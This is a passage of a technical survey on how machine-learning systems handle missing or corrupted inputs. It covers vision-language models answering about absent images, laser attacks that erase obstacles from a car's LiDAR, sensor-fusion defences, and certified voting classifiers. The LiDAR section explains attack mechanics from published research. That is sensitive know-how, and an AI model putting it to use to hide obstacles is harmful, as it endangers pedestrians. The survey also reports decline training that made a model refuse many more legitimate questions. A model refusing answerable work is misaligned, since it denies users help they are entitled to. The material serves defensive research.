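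Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, propose that models answer questions about missing images in two ways. A model may guess from the wording of the question or form an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. Removing revealing wording from tests and training data would address only the guessing. The researchers could often detect signs of such answers in the models' internal activity, but they did not test whether changing that activity would prevent the answers.

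### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training allows these answers. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average training loss than the best model that uses it, by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If the answer to a question is "no" 99% of the time and the image always settles it, the difference is only 0.08 bits. Training therefore gives the model little reason to use the image. And if every training example has a suitable image, nothing in training determines what the model should do without one.

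The remedy resembles modality dropout, but it trains the model to decline when the correct image is missing. During training, each question appears in turn with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind, and the model should answer only the first. Modality dropout trains the model to answer from the text, which makes sense for a meme's caption but not for a question about an X-ray.

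The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Image shown | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Answered as if the image supported the question | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of another kind | Same | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Same | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Declined to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training nearly eliminated answers about blank images, but the model also refused many more legitimate questions. The refusal rate varied from 3.5% to 25% between runs. The model still answered about a quarter of the questions that came with a wrong image of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. Another AI model judged the answers. A comparison with human labels suggests that it counted too many as unsupported, so the true rates are probably lower.

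Training the model to decline questions with one kind of unsuitable image also taught it to decline with some other kinds, but not all. When Ahmed and colleagues trained it on only correct and blank images, it declined every question with a blank image but answered about 92% of those with a wrong one. When they trained it on correct images and wrong ones of the same kind, it answered only 5% of the questions with wrong images of another kind, which it had not seen in training, but 62% of those with blank images. When they trained it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images, it still answered 77% of the questions with blank or wrong images.

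A separate program can also check whether the image fits the question before the model answers. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of these checks prevented about as many unsupported answers as the training did. But when given the correct image, the trained model answered 45% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% or less for the original model with a check.

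## Driving systems that lose LiDAR or camera data

A moving car that loses sensor data still has to keep driving, slow down or stop, whereas a chatbot that receives no image can decline to answer. Self-driving systems usually carry several kinds of sensor, partly so that one can compensate when another fails, but whether this works depends on how the software combines their data.

### Two sensors and one map

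A camera records colour and texture in fine detail, which helps to tell a cyclist from a pedestrian, but its images do not directly show distance. A LiDAR sensor measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so a pulse that returns after 133 nanoseconds has travelled about 40 metres, to an object 20 metres away and back. Each reflection gives one point in space, and together the points form a *point cloud*. LiDAR works in the dark, but its points have no colour and become sparse at a distance.

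Combining sensors, or *sensor fusion*, relies on the assumption that at least one of them will provide reliable information under most conditions (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024, *Navigating Threats*).

BEVFusion, a well-known detector, combines the two sensors on a map of the road from above. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, explain how it works:

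1. One neural network extracts features from the camera images, and another extracts features from the point cloud.
2. For each position in an image, the camera network estimates how likely each distance is, and spreads the features over those distances in proportion.
3. The software adds up the features in each vertical column, which gives one flat map per sensor.
4. A further network takes both maps, evens out small misalignments between them and produces a combined map.
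5. The final layers mark the position, size, direction and speed of each object.

If the camera network gives a pedestrian a 60% chance of being 20 metres away, 30% for 25 metres and 10% for 30 metres, it places 60% of the pedestrian's features at 20 metres and divides the rest between 25 and 30 metres. The LiDAR map shows the pedestrian at a single distance, so losing the LiDAR usually does more damage than losing the cameras.

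The usual measure of a detector is *mean average precision* (mAP), which is higher when the detector finds more objects in the right place with fewer false alarms. It is averaged over object types and has a maximum of 100. On nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, BEVFusion scores 68.5 with both sensors. A version built for LiDAR alone scores 64.7, and one built for cameras alone scores 35.6.

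### Removing an obstacle's points

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can delete a real obstacle from the point cloud. LiDAR systems automatically discard reflections that seem to come from very close to the sensor, because such readings are unreliable. The attacker uses laser light to create false reflections in this zone, which displace the real reflections from the obstacle. The system then discards the false reflections, so the detector receives neither.

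The false light corrupts the LiDAR measurement, and the filter removes the corrupted points, leaving a gap in the point cloud. Gaps are normal because pulses aimed at open sky never come back, so the software would not normally treat this one as missing data. The detector then interprets the pedestrian's location as empty space. The attacker doesn't need to know the detector's weights, because the data is lost before the detector runs.

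Hiding an object requires removing only a small share of the points. The sensor in these experiments can record up to 28,800 points per rotation, and a traffic cone three metres away accounted for about 100 of them. Removing the whole cone required hiding an area six degrees wide, which holds about 480 points. Deleting 480 points at random from a full scan would remove, on average, fewer than two of the cone's points.

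Cao and colleagues tested three detectors that combine camera and LiDAR data. They took 200 pedestrians and vehicles from real recordings, deleted the LiDAR points in software and left the camera images untouched. The table shows the share of obstacles each detector found.

| Detector | Pedestrians, no attack | Pedestrians, hidden area half the full width | Pedestrians, full removal | Vehicles, no attack | Vehicles, full removal |
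|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum-ConvNet | 73% | 4% | 4% | 72% | 6% |
| AVOD | 80% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 8% |
| Autoware | 63% | 4% | 0% | 44% | 0% |

Cao and colleagues reported that detection fell by 43 to 76 percentage points, depending on the detector and on how precisely it had to locate the obstacle. For pedestrians, hiding an area half as wide as full removal requires was enough to cause almost all of the drop.

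All of these obstacles were still visible in the camera images. Autoware's fusion discards the camera detections because it confirms an obstacle only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least 50%. Frustum-ConvNet starts with regions detected in the camera image, but it needs LiDAR points inside each region to locate the object, and there were none. All three designs depend on both sensors, although the purpose of having two was to have a backup if one failed.

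### From missing points to a collision

In an outdoor test with a stationary car, all of a pedestrian's points vanished as the person walked through the hidden area. Cao and colleagues then drove a car at about 5 km/h towards a traffic cone, starting five metres away. The attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time, and all of them 83.6% of the time.

The collisions happened only in a simulator, where a car accelerated to 32 km/h on a single-lane road and the attack worked perfectly within the hidden area. The simulated car hit the obstacle even when the attack hid it for only 40% of the drive. Once an obstacle reappears, a car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of

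v² / (2a)

to stop. With hard braking at 6 metres per second squared, this is about 16 cm at 5 km/h and 6.6 metres at 32 km/h, before any reaction time.

Cao and colleagues tested the physical attack only up to 10 metres from the sensor, and it weakened with distance. In simulation, the car stopped more than 10 metres short of the obstacle when there was no attack, so the simulated attack had to begin farther away than the physical tests had reached to cause a collision. The experiments also used one LiDAR sensor of a type that Guesmi and Shafique class as first-generation, dating from 2016.

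Newer LiDAR sensors are harder to fool. In Guesmi and Shafique's comparison, most of the newer models vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it harder for an attacker to fake a matching reflection, while none of the first-generation models does. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) also report in *SoK* that three things limit such attacks: protections in newer LiDARs, the small number of false points an attacker can create, and the narrow angles those points can cover. The newer sensors' protections lower the risk for new cars but not for cars that still use older sensors.

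Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones. They draw each attack as a chain of errors from the sensor to the physical harm, and state the conditions under which one error causes the next. In their worked example, the attacker makes a car brake by adding a fake vehicle to the sensor data rather than removing a real one. A fake directly in front makes the car brake at once, but creating objects within five metres of a modern sensor is difficult. A fake at medium range can also make the car brake if it persists over many scans. The tracking software then follows it as a moving vehicle, the prediction software extends its path until it conflicts with the car's own, and the planning software brakes hard.

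A removal has to get through the same stages, but tracking can help the defender. Software that detected a pedestrian a moment ago can keep that pedestrian on its map through a few empty scans, so the attack must start before the first detection or last longer than the tracker keeps objects it no longer detects. Zhang and colleagues therefore count an attack that works in fewer than 90% of scans as only intermittently effective. If each scan independently had a 92.7% chance of losing nearly all of the cone, the chance of ten such scans in a row, about one second of driving, would be 47%. Aiming errors probably come in clusters, though, which would make long runs of hidden scans more common.

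### When a sensor fails by itself

Accidental failures often disable a whole sensor. In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) trained their detector with modality dropout, hiding a sensor at random with 15% probability. The detector kept 85.2% of its mAP without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR. They did not test a version trained without dropout, so the results do not show how much dropout contributed.

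*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) changes BEVFusion so that it averages the LiDAR and camera maps when both sensors work and passes on the remaining map unchanged when one is missing. The later layers were trained on a shuffled mixture of complete, LiDAR-only and camera-only cases. The table compares SB-BEVFusion with plain BEVFusion, MambaFusion and UniBEV, an earlier design for missing sensors.

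| Detector | mAP, both sensors | mAP, LiDAR only | mAP, cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.4 | 1.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 63.8 | 50.4 |

Without LiDAR, plain BEVFusion detects almost nothing, although the camera-only version scores 35.6. Text-and-image models that lost the image showed the same pattern. SB-BEVFusion comes close to a LiDAR-only model when the cameras fail, but it recovers only part of the loss when the LiDAR fails. Essl and colleagues kept the camera network fixed and retrained only the later layers, which may have limited the recovery.

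Other detectors vary just as widely. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) compares seven under a complete loss of LiDAR. TransFusion and SparseFusion score zero, while the best, MoME, drops from 71.2 to 42.4. All seven score between 64 and 72 on complete data, so a normal accuracy test would not reveal which ones fail without LiDAR.

Narayanan and colleagues write that MambaFusion's remaining performance preserves essential safety margins. But a third of the mAP is a large loss, and no test in their paper shows whether a car could drive safely at that level of performance.

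The harm from partial LiDAR loss depends heavily on where the gaps fall. Thinning out the point cloud lowered MambaFusion's score only from 74.9 to 74.6, and cutting pieces out of the cloud lowered the score to 74.3. When the LiDAR lost part of its field of view, the score fell to 46.0. Scattered losses do little harm because neighbouring points carry much the same information, like neighbouring pixels in a handwritten digit. Losing a whole sector removes the neighbours too. Deleting LiDAR points at random is therefore a poor test of a model's resistance to a removal attack.

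### When a bad sensor is worse than none

A corrupted sensor can do more harm than a missing one because the detector keeps using the corrupted data. Essl and colleagues tested both conditions using the *nuScenes detection score*, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as size, direction and speed, and has a maximum of 1.

| Detector | Both sensors clean | Severe camera fog | Cameras absent |
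|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.703 | 0.345 | 0.536 |
| UniBEV | 0.685 | 0.365 | 0.653 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.697 | 0.357 | 0.696 |

All three detectors would have done much better with the cameras switched off. SB-BEVFusion would have lost almost no performance, but its LiDAR-only mode did not activate because it was still receiving the foggy images. This assumes that the fog left the LiDAR data intact, as the label "camera fog" implies.

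Thai and colleagues report a more extreme case, in which MoME scored 42.4 with no LiDAR data but only 10.8 when its LiDAR data contained *crosstalk*, interference from other sensors' pulses. Crosstalk barely affected most other detectors, so either MoME is unusually sensitive to it or something went wrong in that test.

*Perception Beyond the Visible* (Mohan, 2026) reports the same problem in a related task, which involves labelling every LiDAR point with the type of thing it belongs to and separating individual objects. Sensor failures and misalignment lowered the scores of leading methods by 5 to 16 points.

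A fusion model can still benefit from a damaged sensor. Kumar and colleagues blurred parts of the camera images to imitate a dirty or fogged lens, and BEVFusion's mAP fell from 68.5 to 65.7, still above the 64.7 of LiDAR alone. When they instead deleted LiDAR points at random, mAP fell to 50.1, well above the 35.6 of cameras alone. This damage was probably easier to tolerate because the remaining LiDAR points were all genuine and much of each image stayed sharp. A rule that shut off a sensor at the first sign of damage would have discarded useful data in both cases.

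### Detecting the gap

If the system can tell that data are missing, it can stop treating the gap as empty road. Cao and colleagues first tried two existing defences against other LiDAR attacks, and neither worked. One of them, CARLO, removes objects that have too few points to be real. When the attack left a few of a pedestrian's points in place, CARLO sometimes removed those too. As a result, an attacker could hide a pedestrian from a detector with CARLO by hiding an area about a fifth narrower than was needed without it.

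They then proposed two detectors. The first uses shadows, the areas behind objects where the ground has no points because the objects block the laser pulses. When an attack removes an object, its shadow remains. This method caught 91.2% of removals but raised a false alarm in 17.5% of normal scenes. For a LiDAR that scans ten times a second, that would be almost two false alarms per second.

The second detector sorts all points by their horizontal direction and raises an alarm if it finds a gap wider than one degree. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones. It correctly classified 99.98% of more than 7,480 normal scenes and took about 8 milliseconds per scene. At ten scans a second, that error rate would mean about seven false alarms per hour if the scenes are typical of ordinary driving. Waiting for three suspicious scans in a row would remove brief false alarms but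 delay the response by 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 32 km/h travels 2.7 metres.

Cao and colleagues tested their detectors only on attacks that made no attempt to avoid them. The second detector's near-perfect score is good evidence that it catches the original attack, but it may not catch attacks adapted to evade it. It looks for directions with no points at all, so an attacker could evade it by leaving a few scattered points in the hidden area. This seems feasible in principle because the fusion detectors missed most pedestrians well before all the points were removed, though it would require finer control than the experiments showed. An attacker could also switch to a method that adds points, which Cao and colleagues say this detector cannot catch.

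### Trusting the better sensor

Instead of an all-or-nothing alarm, a detector can give each sensor a weight that depends on how reliable it seems. MambaFusion estimates an uncertainty for each sensor at each position on the map. Leaving out a further learned factor, it combines the camera features C and the LiDAR features L as

(C/σ_C² + L/σ_L²) / (1/σ_C² + 1/σ_L²),

where σ_C and σ_L are the estimated typical errors. The detector applies this to features, but distances show the effect more clearly. Suppose the LiDAR puts a car at 20 metres with a typical error of 0.1, and the camera puts it at 23 metres with a typical error of 1. The combined estimate is 20.03 metres. Now a fault changes the LiDAR reading to 30 metres. If the network notices and raises the LiDAR's error to 5, the estimate is 23.3 metres, close to the camera's. If it does not notice, the estimate is 29.9, and the working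 camera has almost no influence.

The method therefore depends on the uncertainty estimate. Mohan's version, which gives unreliable camera features less weight, lost only 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for a strong competitor. These failures were accidental kinds of damage, whereas an attacker would aim for data that are wrong but look reliable.

*SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) chooses which sensor data to use for each object separately. Its detector has a camera branch, a LiDAR branch and a fused branch. A small network, the router, sends each possible object to one branch based on the data around that object and general conditions such as weather. A distant pedestrian with few LiDAR points might go to the camera branch, while a nearby truck goes to the fused one.

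In fog, SARFusion scored 69.2 mAP, against 61.4 for the next best detector in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. They left out RoboFusion, for which Narayanan and colleagues list 67.0 in fog on the same benchmark. That cuts SARFusion's lead to about two points, and in snow RoboFusion is ahead, 67.1 to 64.8. Adding the router to the three branches raised the score on clean data from 52.4 to 70.8. When the LiDAR failed completely, the router sent most objects to the camera branch, as it should, but Zhao and colleagues don't report accuracy for that case.

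Whoever controls the input can influence the routing, as with separate models for loan applicants. An attacker who degraded the camera images could make the system rely more on the LiDAR, and then remove the pedestrian from the LiDAR data. Carrying out both attacks at once would be harder than one, but the router would make the second more effective.

### Repairing the features first

Thai and colleagues leave the trained detector unchanged and insert small networks that correct each sensor's features before fusion. For camera features C, the corrected version is

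C′ = C + γ·R(C),

where R is the repair network and γ sets the size of the correction. Training starts with γ at zero, so at first the system behaves exactly like the original, and it then adjusts only the repair networks. In use, they need no information about what kind of damage has occurred.

Across 20 kinds of corruption, repairing the data from both sensors raised the average precision for cars from 73.65 to 77.01 without lowering it on clean data. Most of the gain came in bad weather, where the score rose from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain. The repair added 3.5 milliseconds to a processing time of 43.5 milliseconds on one of the two detectors timed.

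When the LiDAR failed completely, however, repair lowered MoME's mAP slightly, from 42.4 to 42.1. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses evidence that is still present and does not replace a missing sensor. A removal attack deletes the evidence that such a repair would need. The points around the hidden pedestrian are genuine and need no correction, so an attacker would not have to adapt to the repair.

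### Checking one sensor against another

The camera images in Cao and colleagues' tests still contained evidence of the obstacles, so the most direct defence is to check one sensor against the other. How well this works depends on what the system does when they disagree. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of real obstacles and reports a false one in 1% of scans, and that their errors are independent.

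| Rule | Obstacles missed | False obstacles | Obstacles missed when an attack blanks the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors must agree | 19% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Either sensor is enough | 1% | 2% | 10% |

No fixed rule for combining two sensors protects against both fake and hidden obstacles. If a car requires both sensors to agree, an attacker must deceive both to create a fake vehicle, but only one to hide a real obstacle. If it accepts a detection from either sensor, the car can still detect a pedestrian hidden from one of them, but a fake obstacle on one sensor can make it brake.

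Camera and LiDAR data can also disagree without an attacker. Narayanan and colleagues cite studies in which vibration and heat rotated sensors out of alignment by 0.5 to 2 degrees. At 30 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide spans slightly less than one degree, so a one-degree misalignment would completely separate the camera's outline from the LiDAR's, and a rule that requires 50% overlap would drop the pedestrian. MambaFusion includes a step that learns to realign the camera and LiDAR maps. Under a one-degree rotation and a 10 cm shift, an early version lost 3.2 points of the nuScenes detection score (out of 100) with this step and 5.3 without it.

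A third sensor, such as radar, allows a majority vote. With the same error rates, a system that required two of the three sensors to agree would miss 2.8% of obstacles and report a false one in 0.03% of scans. If an attack then blanked the LiDAR, the camera and radar would both have to detect an obstacle, and the system would miss 19% of them. A fake reading from one sensor still could not make the system report an obstacle. For some classifiers that vote this way, it is possible to prove how much corruption they can withstand.

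An attacker has to deceive more than one sensor in the same place at the same time to defeat a cross-check. Doing so is feasible, since Cao and colleagues cite earlier work on physical objects designed to escape detection by both cameras and LiDAR. But it is still harder than defeating any defence that examines the LiDAR data alone.

### Slowing down and stopping

When the system can't tell which sensor is right, the car can drive more slowly. The farther away an object is, the less reliably a detector finds it. Even with both sensors working, MambaFusion's mAP is 80.0 within 20 metres and 56.0 beyond 30. If the system can rely on its detections only up to a distance R, a safe speed v satisfies

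vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ R,

where τ is the reaction time. With a reaction time of half a second and moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car with a reliable range of 50 metres can travel at up to 57 km/h. If the range shrinks to 20 metres, the limit is 34 km/h. A partial failure can thus lead to a lower speed and a total one to a stop, ideally at the side of the road.

Slowing down does not require the software to guess what is in the gap, so it is the hardest response for an attacker to exploit to cause a collision with a hidden pedestrian. But the car will slow down only if the software detects that something is wrong, which it will not do if an attack gets past both the gap detector and the cross-check.

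An attacker may also want the car to stop. Someone who can trigger the alarm at will can halt traffic at a junction, or make a car brake hard in front of a lorry. Zhang and colleagues' fake vehicle has the same effect. Responding to an alarm by slowing down gradually, rather than making an emergency stop, reduces this danger and makes seven false alarms an hour easier to tolerate.

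## Classifiers that vote over parts of their input

A camera and a radar can outvote a spoofed LiDAR because each sensor produces its own detection. A classifier with a single kind of input can also use voting. The developer divides the features into separate blocks, trains one model on each block, and uses the answer that most of the models give. Unlike worst-case training such as FDROP, this vote provides a certificate, because an altered feature reaches only one model and so can change at most one vote.

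### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a spam filter consists of 25 models, each with its own block of words. For one email, 18 models vote "spam" and seven vote "legitimate". Corrupting a feature can flip at most one of the 18 votes. After five corrupted features, the vote is at worst 13 to 12, and the filter still blocks the email. A sixth could make it 12 to 13. The certificate for this email therefore covers any five features, whatever values the spammer gives them.

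If the system knows that features are missing, the affected models can abstain. Each missing feature then removes a vote from the winning side without adding one to the other. Ten missing features reduce an 18-to-7 vote to 8 to 7, and an eleventh produces a tie.

In general, if the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the outcome cannot change as long as

2c + m < a − b,

where c is the number of corrupted features and m the number known to be missing. With a lead of 11, for example, the filter can withstand three corrupted and four missing features, which leave at worst 11 votes to 10.

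In the worst case, a missing feature that is detected thus does half as much damage as an undetected corruption, provided the affected models abstain. A model that fills the gap with an average and votes anyway may vote wrongly, so the missing feature then has to count as a corruption.

Abstaining also wastes information, because a model missing one feature ignores the rest of its block. If each feature is missing 1% of the time, independently of the others, a model with 100 features has a complete block 37% of the time, compared with 91% for a model with nine. People who control their own data can also influence which models vote. A loan applicant who loses 13 to 12 could win by withholding one feature from each of two models that voted against the loan. The truthful ensembles for admissions and credit remove this incentive.

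### Estimating the worst case from ordinary test data

*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) shows how to bound a voting classifier's error under attack without simulating the attack. For each intact test case, the method calculates the correct answer's lead in votes over its strongest rival. Corrupting c votes can reduce this lead by at most 2c, so every case with a lead of more than 2c will still be classified correctly.

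In one experiment, 25 models voted on whether a printed character was italic. The vote was wrong about 6% of the time on intact data. Based on the winning side's lead in each vote, corrupting five features could raise this to at most 10% on the 5,248 characters sampled. The true worst case could be somewhat higher, but by the paper's theorem, the chance that it exceeds 12% is at most about 1.5%.

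If each model uses k of the n features, the number of corrupted features that a vote can withstand is roughly proportional to n/k. To withstand twice as many, the developer has to give each model half as many features.

Mesterharm and colleagues expect the method to be most useful when there is no adversary, such as when a sensor starts to malfunction. They tested it with a simple simulated fault that moved the values of informative features to the opposite side of their average. On the task of detecting attack traffic from hijacked devices, the voting classifiers withstood about twice as many corrupted features as an ordinary random forest before making many errors.

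### Randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, replace the fixed blocks with thousands of random subsets of an image's pixels:

1. The software keeps k randomly chosen pixels and marks all the others as absent.
2. A neural network, trained on images with most of their pixels absent, classifies what remains.
3. The software repeats this with new random subsets and gives the most common answer.

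Suppose an attacker alters ρ of the image's d pixels. A random subset that contains none of them looks exactly as it did before the attack, so the network gives the same answer. Only the other subsets can change their votes, and their share is

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. If the winning answer has more than half of the votes even after losing a share Δ, no change to ρ pixels can overturn it.

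An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With k = 45 and eight altered pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the certificate requires about 88% of the subsets to agree. Under this formula, even a unanimous vote certifies robustness to at most 11 altered pixels. There are too many subsets to try them all, so Levine and Feizi based each certificate on 10,000 random ones. Each certificate therefore holds with 95% confidence.

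The table shows the median certificate, which is the number of pixels that can be altered in at least half of the test images without changing the classifier's prediction. Misclassified images count as failures. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Pixels per image | Median certificate | Accuracy with ablation | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
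|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 8 pixels | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 7 pixels | 78.3% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 16 pixels | 61.0% | 76.2% |

Keeping more pixels makes the classifier more accurate but easier to attack. With 100 pixels instead of 45, accuracy on MNIST rises to 98.75%, but the median certificate falls to four pixels.

Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier and had to change a median of 31 pixels to fool it, compared with nine for an ordinary network and 22 for the best earlier defence. The true limit for a typical digit therefore lies between eight and 31. The certificate of eight holds against any attack, whereas a better attack might fool the ordinary network by changing fewer than nine pixels.

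Levine and Feizi's results also support the rule that missing features do less damage when the model can tell they are missing. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues replaced the discarded pixels with random values, so the network could not tell which pixels were genuine. Its median certificate was four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet, compared with eight and 16 for Levine and Feizi's method. The gaps don't need a special symbol, as long as the network can recognise them. When Levine and Feizi filled them with the average shade of grey, the certificate was seven pixels on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Few real MNIST pixels have that shade, so the gaps still stood out.

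In *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020) tightened the calculation and extended it to a classifier's top k answers. For 69.2% of ImageNet images, they certified that the correct answer stays among the top three when an attacker alters five pixels.

If the software could find the corrupted features, it could treat them as missing. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) helps find them for classifiers that vote over random subsets of the features. It ranks features by their importance to the classifier's answer and, in some cases, guarantees that the top-ranked features include a minimum number of those an attacker altered to change that answer.

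### Feature partition aggregation

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, return to fixed, non-overlapping blocks. Their certificate is half the winner's lead, rounded down, with an adjustment for ties. It is certain rather than probable, and it takes far less computing. On CIFAR-10, certifying one prediction took 0.007 seconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for Jia and colleagues' version of ablation, which classifies up to 100,000 subsets.

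The certificate also covers tampering with the training data. Someone who controls one sensor can falsify its reading in every training record, but only one model trains on that reading. The certificate holds only if the labels are genuine, because all the models use them.

When there are more than two possible answers, votes for the third and lower choices don't help decide between the top two. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore add a run-off, in which every model votes again for whichever of the top two answers it scores higher. On CIFAR-10, this raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13.

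Their image models take pixels at regular intervals, so each model gets a coarse view of the whole picture. The table compares the method with the improved version of ablation. *Weather* is a dataset for predicting temperatures, where an answer within 3°C counts as correct, and *Ames* is a dataset for predicting house prices, where the margin is 15%. For these numerical predictions, the method takes the median of the models' answers instead of a vote.

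| Dataset | Features | Accuracy of one ordinary model | Ablation: median certificate, accuracy | Separate blocks: median certificate, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 95.4% | 10, 64.7% | 13, 62.4% |
| MNIST | 784 | 99.6% | 10, 93.1% | 12, 87.2% |
| Weather | 128 | 92.6% | 1, 75.2% | 4, 76.1% |
| Ames | 352 | 88.1% | 1, 67.2% | 3, 65.5% |

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method is less accurate than an ordinary model, by 33 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 12 on MNIST, 17 on Weather and 23 on Ames. Few developers would accept such losses unless they expected attacks. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the loss of accuracy as small in comparison with ablation.

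Using fewer models can raise accuracy but weaken the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, 25 models gave a median certificate of eight pixels with 78.6% accuracy, and five models gave a certificate of two pixels with 91.8% accuracy.

### Random deletion in malware detection

*Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection* (2016) introduced an earlier defence that does not use voting. This defence, *random feature nullification*, sets a random share of the features to zero during both training and use. An attacker can study the network but cannot know which features it will use to check a particular file.

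The paper tested this on 10,000 yes-or-no features from Windows activity logs. The simulated attacker could add up to ten events to a malicious program's log but not remove any, since removing events might break the program. An ordinary network detected 30.0% of the altered programs. With 80% of the features set to zero, detection rose to 62.3%, while accuracy on unaltered programs fell only from 94.0% to 93.1%. Detection rose to 68.8% when the training data also included altered programs.

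At that deletion rate, two of the attacker's ten additions survive on average, and all ten disappear only about 11% of the time. Each check relies on a single random draw, so there is no voting lead from which to calculate a certificate. An attacker can also resubmit the same file to get a new draw, which may be more favorable.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) found that the method's results varied a lot. It also explains that the deletion rate has to be high because an attacker may need to change only a tiny fraction of the features, and light deletion will probably miss the changed ones.

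The malware detector in *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) makes 50 copies of a program's 2,381 features. It removes random groups of about 50 related features from each copy, adds noise to some of the rest, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. Its accuracy on clean files was 99.81%, compared with 99.75% for an ordinary model. With noise in 40% of the groups, its accuracy was 99.32%, compared with 90.28% for the ordinary model.

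These are good results against random damage, but the detector had trained on similar damage. The more realistic test used a program that rewrites malware without changing what it does. The ordinary model still caught 99.80% of those files, which left almost no room for improvement.

The certificate is also weaker than it seems. It limits the total distance between the original and altered features, not the number of features altered. In the paper's worked example, this distance is 0.23, which is too small to cover even one yes-or-no feature flipping from 0 to 1, a change of 1. The formula for the distance comes from a proof for classifiers that add random noise to every feature. Giri and colleagues' detector adds noise to only some features, so the proof does not directly cover it.

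Other malware detectors do certify their predictions against a number of changes. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes one that deletes random bytes and has a certified accuracy of 91% against edits of up to 128 bytes. Many attackers can make larger edits. *AdaptDel* (2025) adjusts the deletion rate to each input, which improves the trade-off between accuracy and the size of the certified edits.

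### Features that fail together

A certificate that covers changes to any five features holds even if they are the most important ones, but it does not account for how hard they are to alter. A spammer can change five words in a minute, while falsifying five blood tests could require access to a laboratory. Dekel and colleagues allowed for such differences by assigning each feature a number for how hard it is to alter.

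One failure can also alter many features at once. Suppose a faulty sensor supplies six features, each in a different block. In the example with 25 models, the fault could turn a vote of 18 to 7 into 12 to 13. If all six features were in the same block, the vote would be at worst 17 to 8. Mesterharm and colleagues therefore recommend keeping features in one block if they are calculated from one another. The average, maximum and trend of a single thermometer's readings belong together, but two thermometers in the same room belong in separate blocks so that each can make up for the loss of the other.

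For images, this conflicts with the aim of giving every model pixels from across the whole picture. If each model takes pixels at regular intervals, neighbouring pixels go to different models, so a sticker that covers 24 pixels can change up to 24 votes. With 180 models, Hammoudeh and Lowd could still certify 41.6% of CIFAR-10 predictions against any 24 altered pixels, adjacent or not. A defence designed for stickers certified between 0% and 72.7%, depending on the sticker's shape. But 24 pixels are only 2.3% of the image, and a mask covers a far larger share of a face.

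### Blocks with too little information

Each model has one vote, however good its features are, so voting wastes information when some features are much better than others. The spam filter with equal weights has the same problem.

Adding models improves the certificate only up to a point, because it also shrinks the blocks. If the blocks are too small, many models vote wrongly, and each wrong vote cancels a correct one. On CIFAR-10, Hammoudeh and Lowd got the largest median certificate, 13 pixels, with 115 models that each used about nine pixels. With 250 models and about four pixels each, the certificate fell to five pixels and accuracy fell to 53.5%.

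Splitting the features also loses information that depends on their combination. If one model classifies a meme's caption and another its picture, neither can recognise an insult that depends on both. Mesterharm and colleagues describe an outcome that is "yes" only if three particular features, out of 1,000, all have the right value. A model with randomly chosen features would need 794 of them to have an even chance of including all three. With such large subsets, nearly every altered feature would be used by most of the models. In their tests on forest types, with 54 features, voting helped only when one or two were corrupted. When more were corrupted, every method did worse than always giving the most common answer.

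*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) tries to make the individual models stronger by choosing each model's features for their importance, their resistance to attack, or both. But the highest-ranked features can then appear in several models, so altering one such feature could change several votes.

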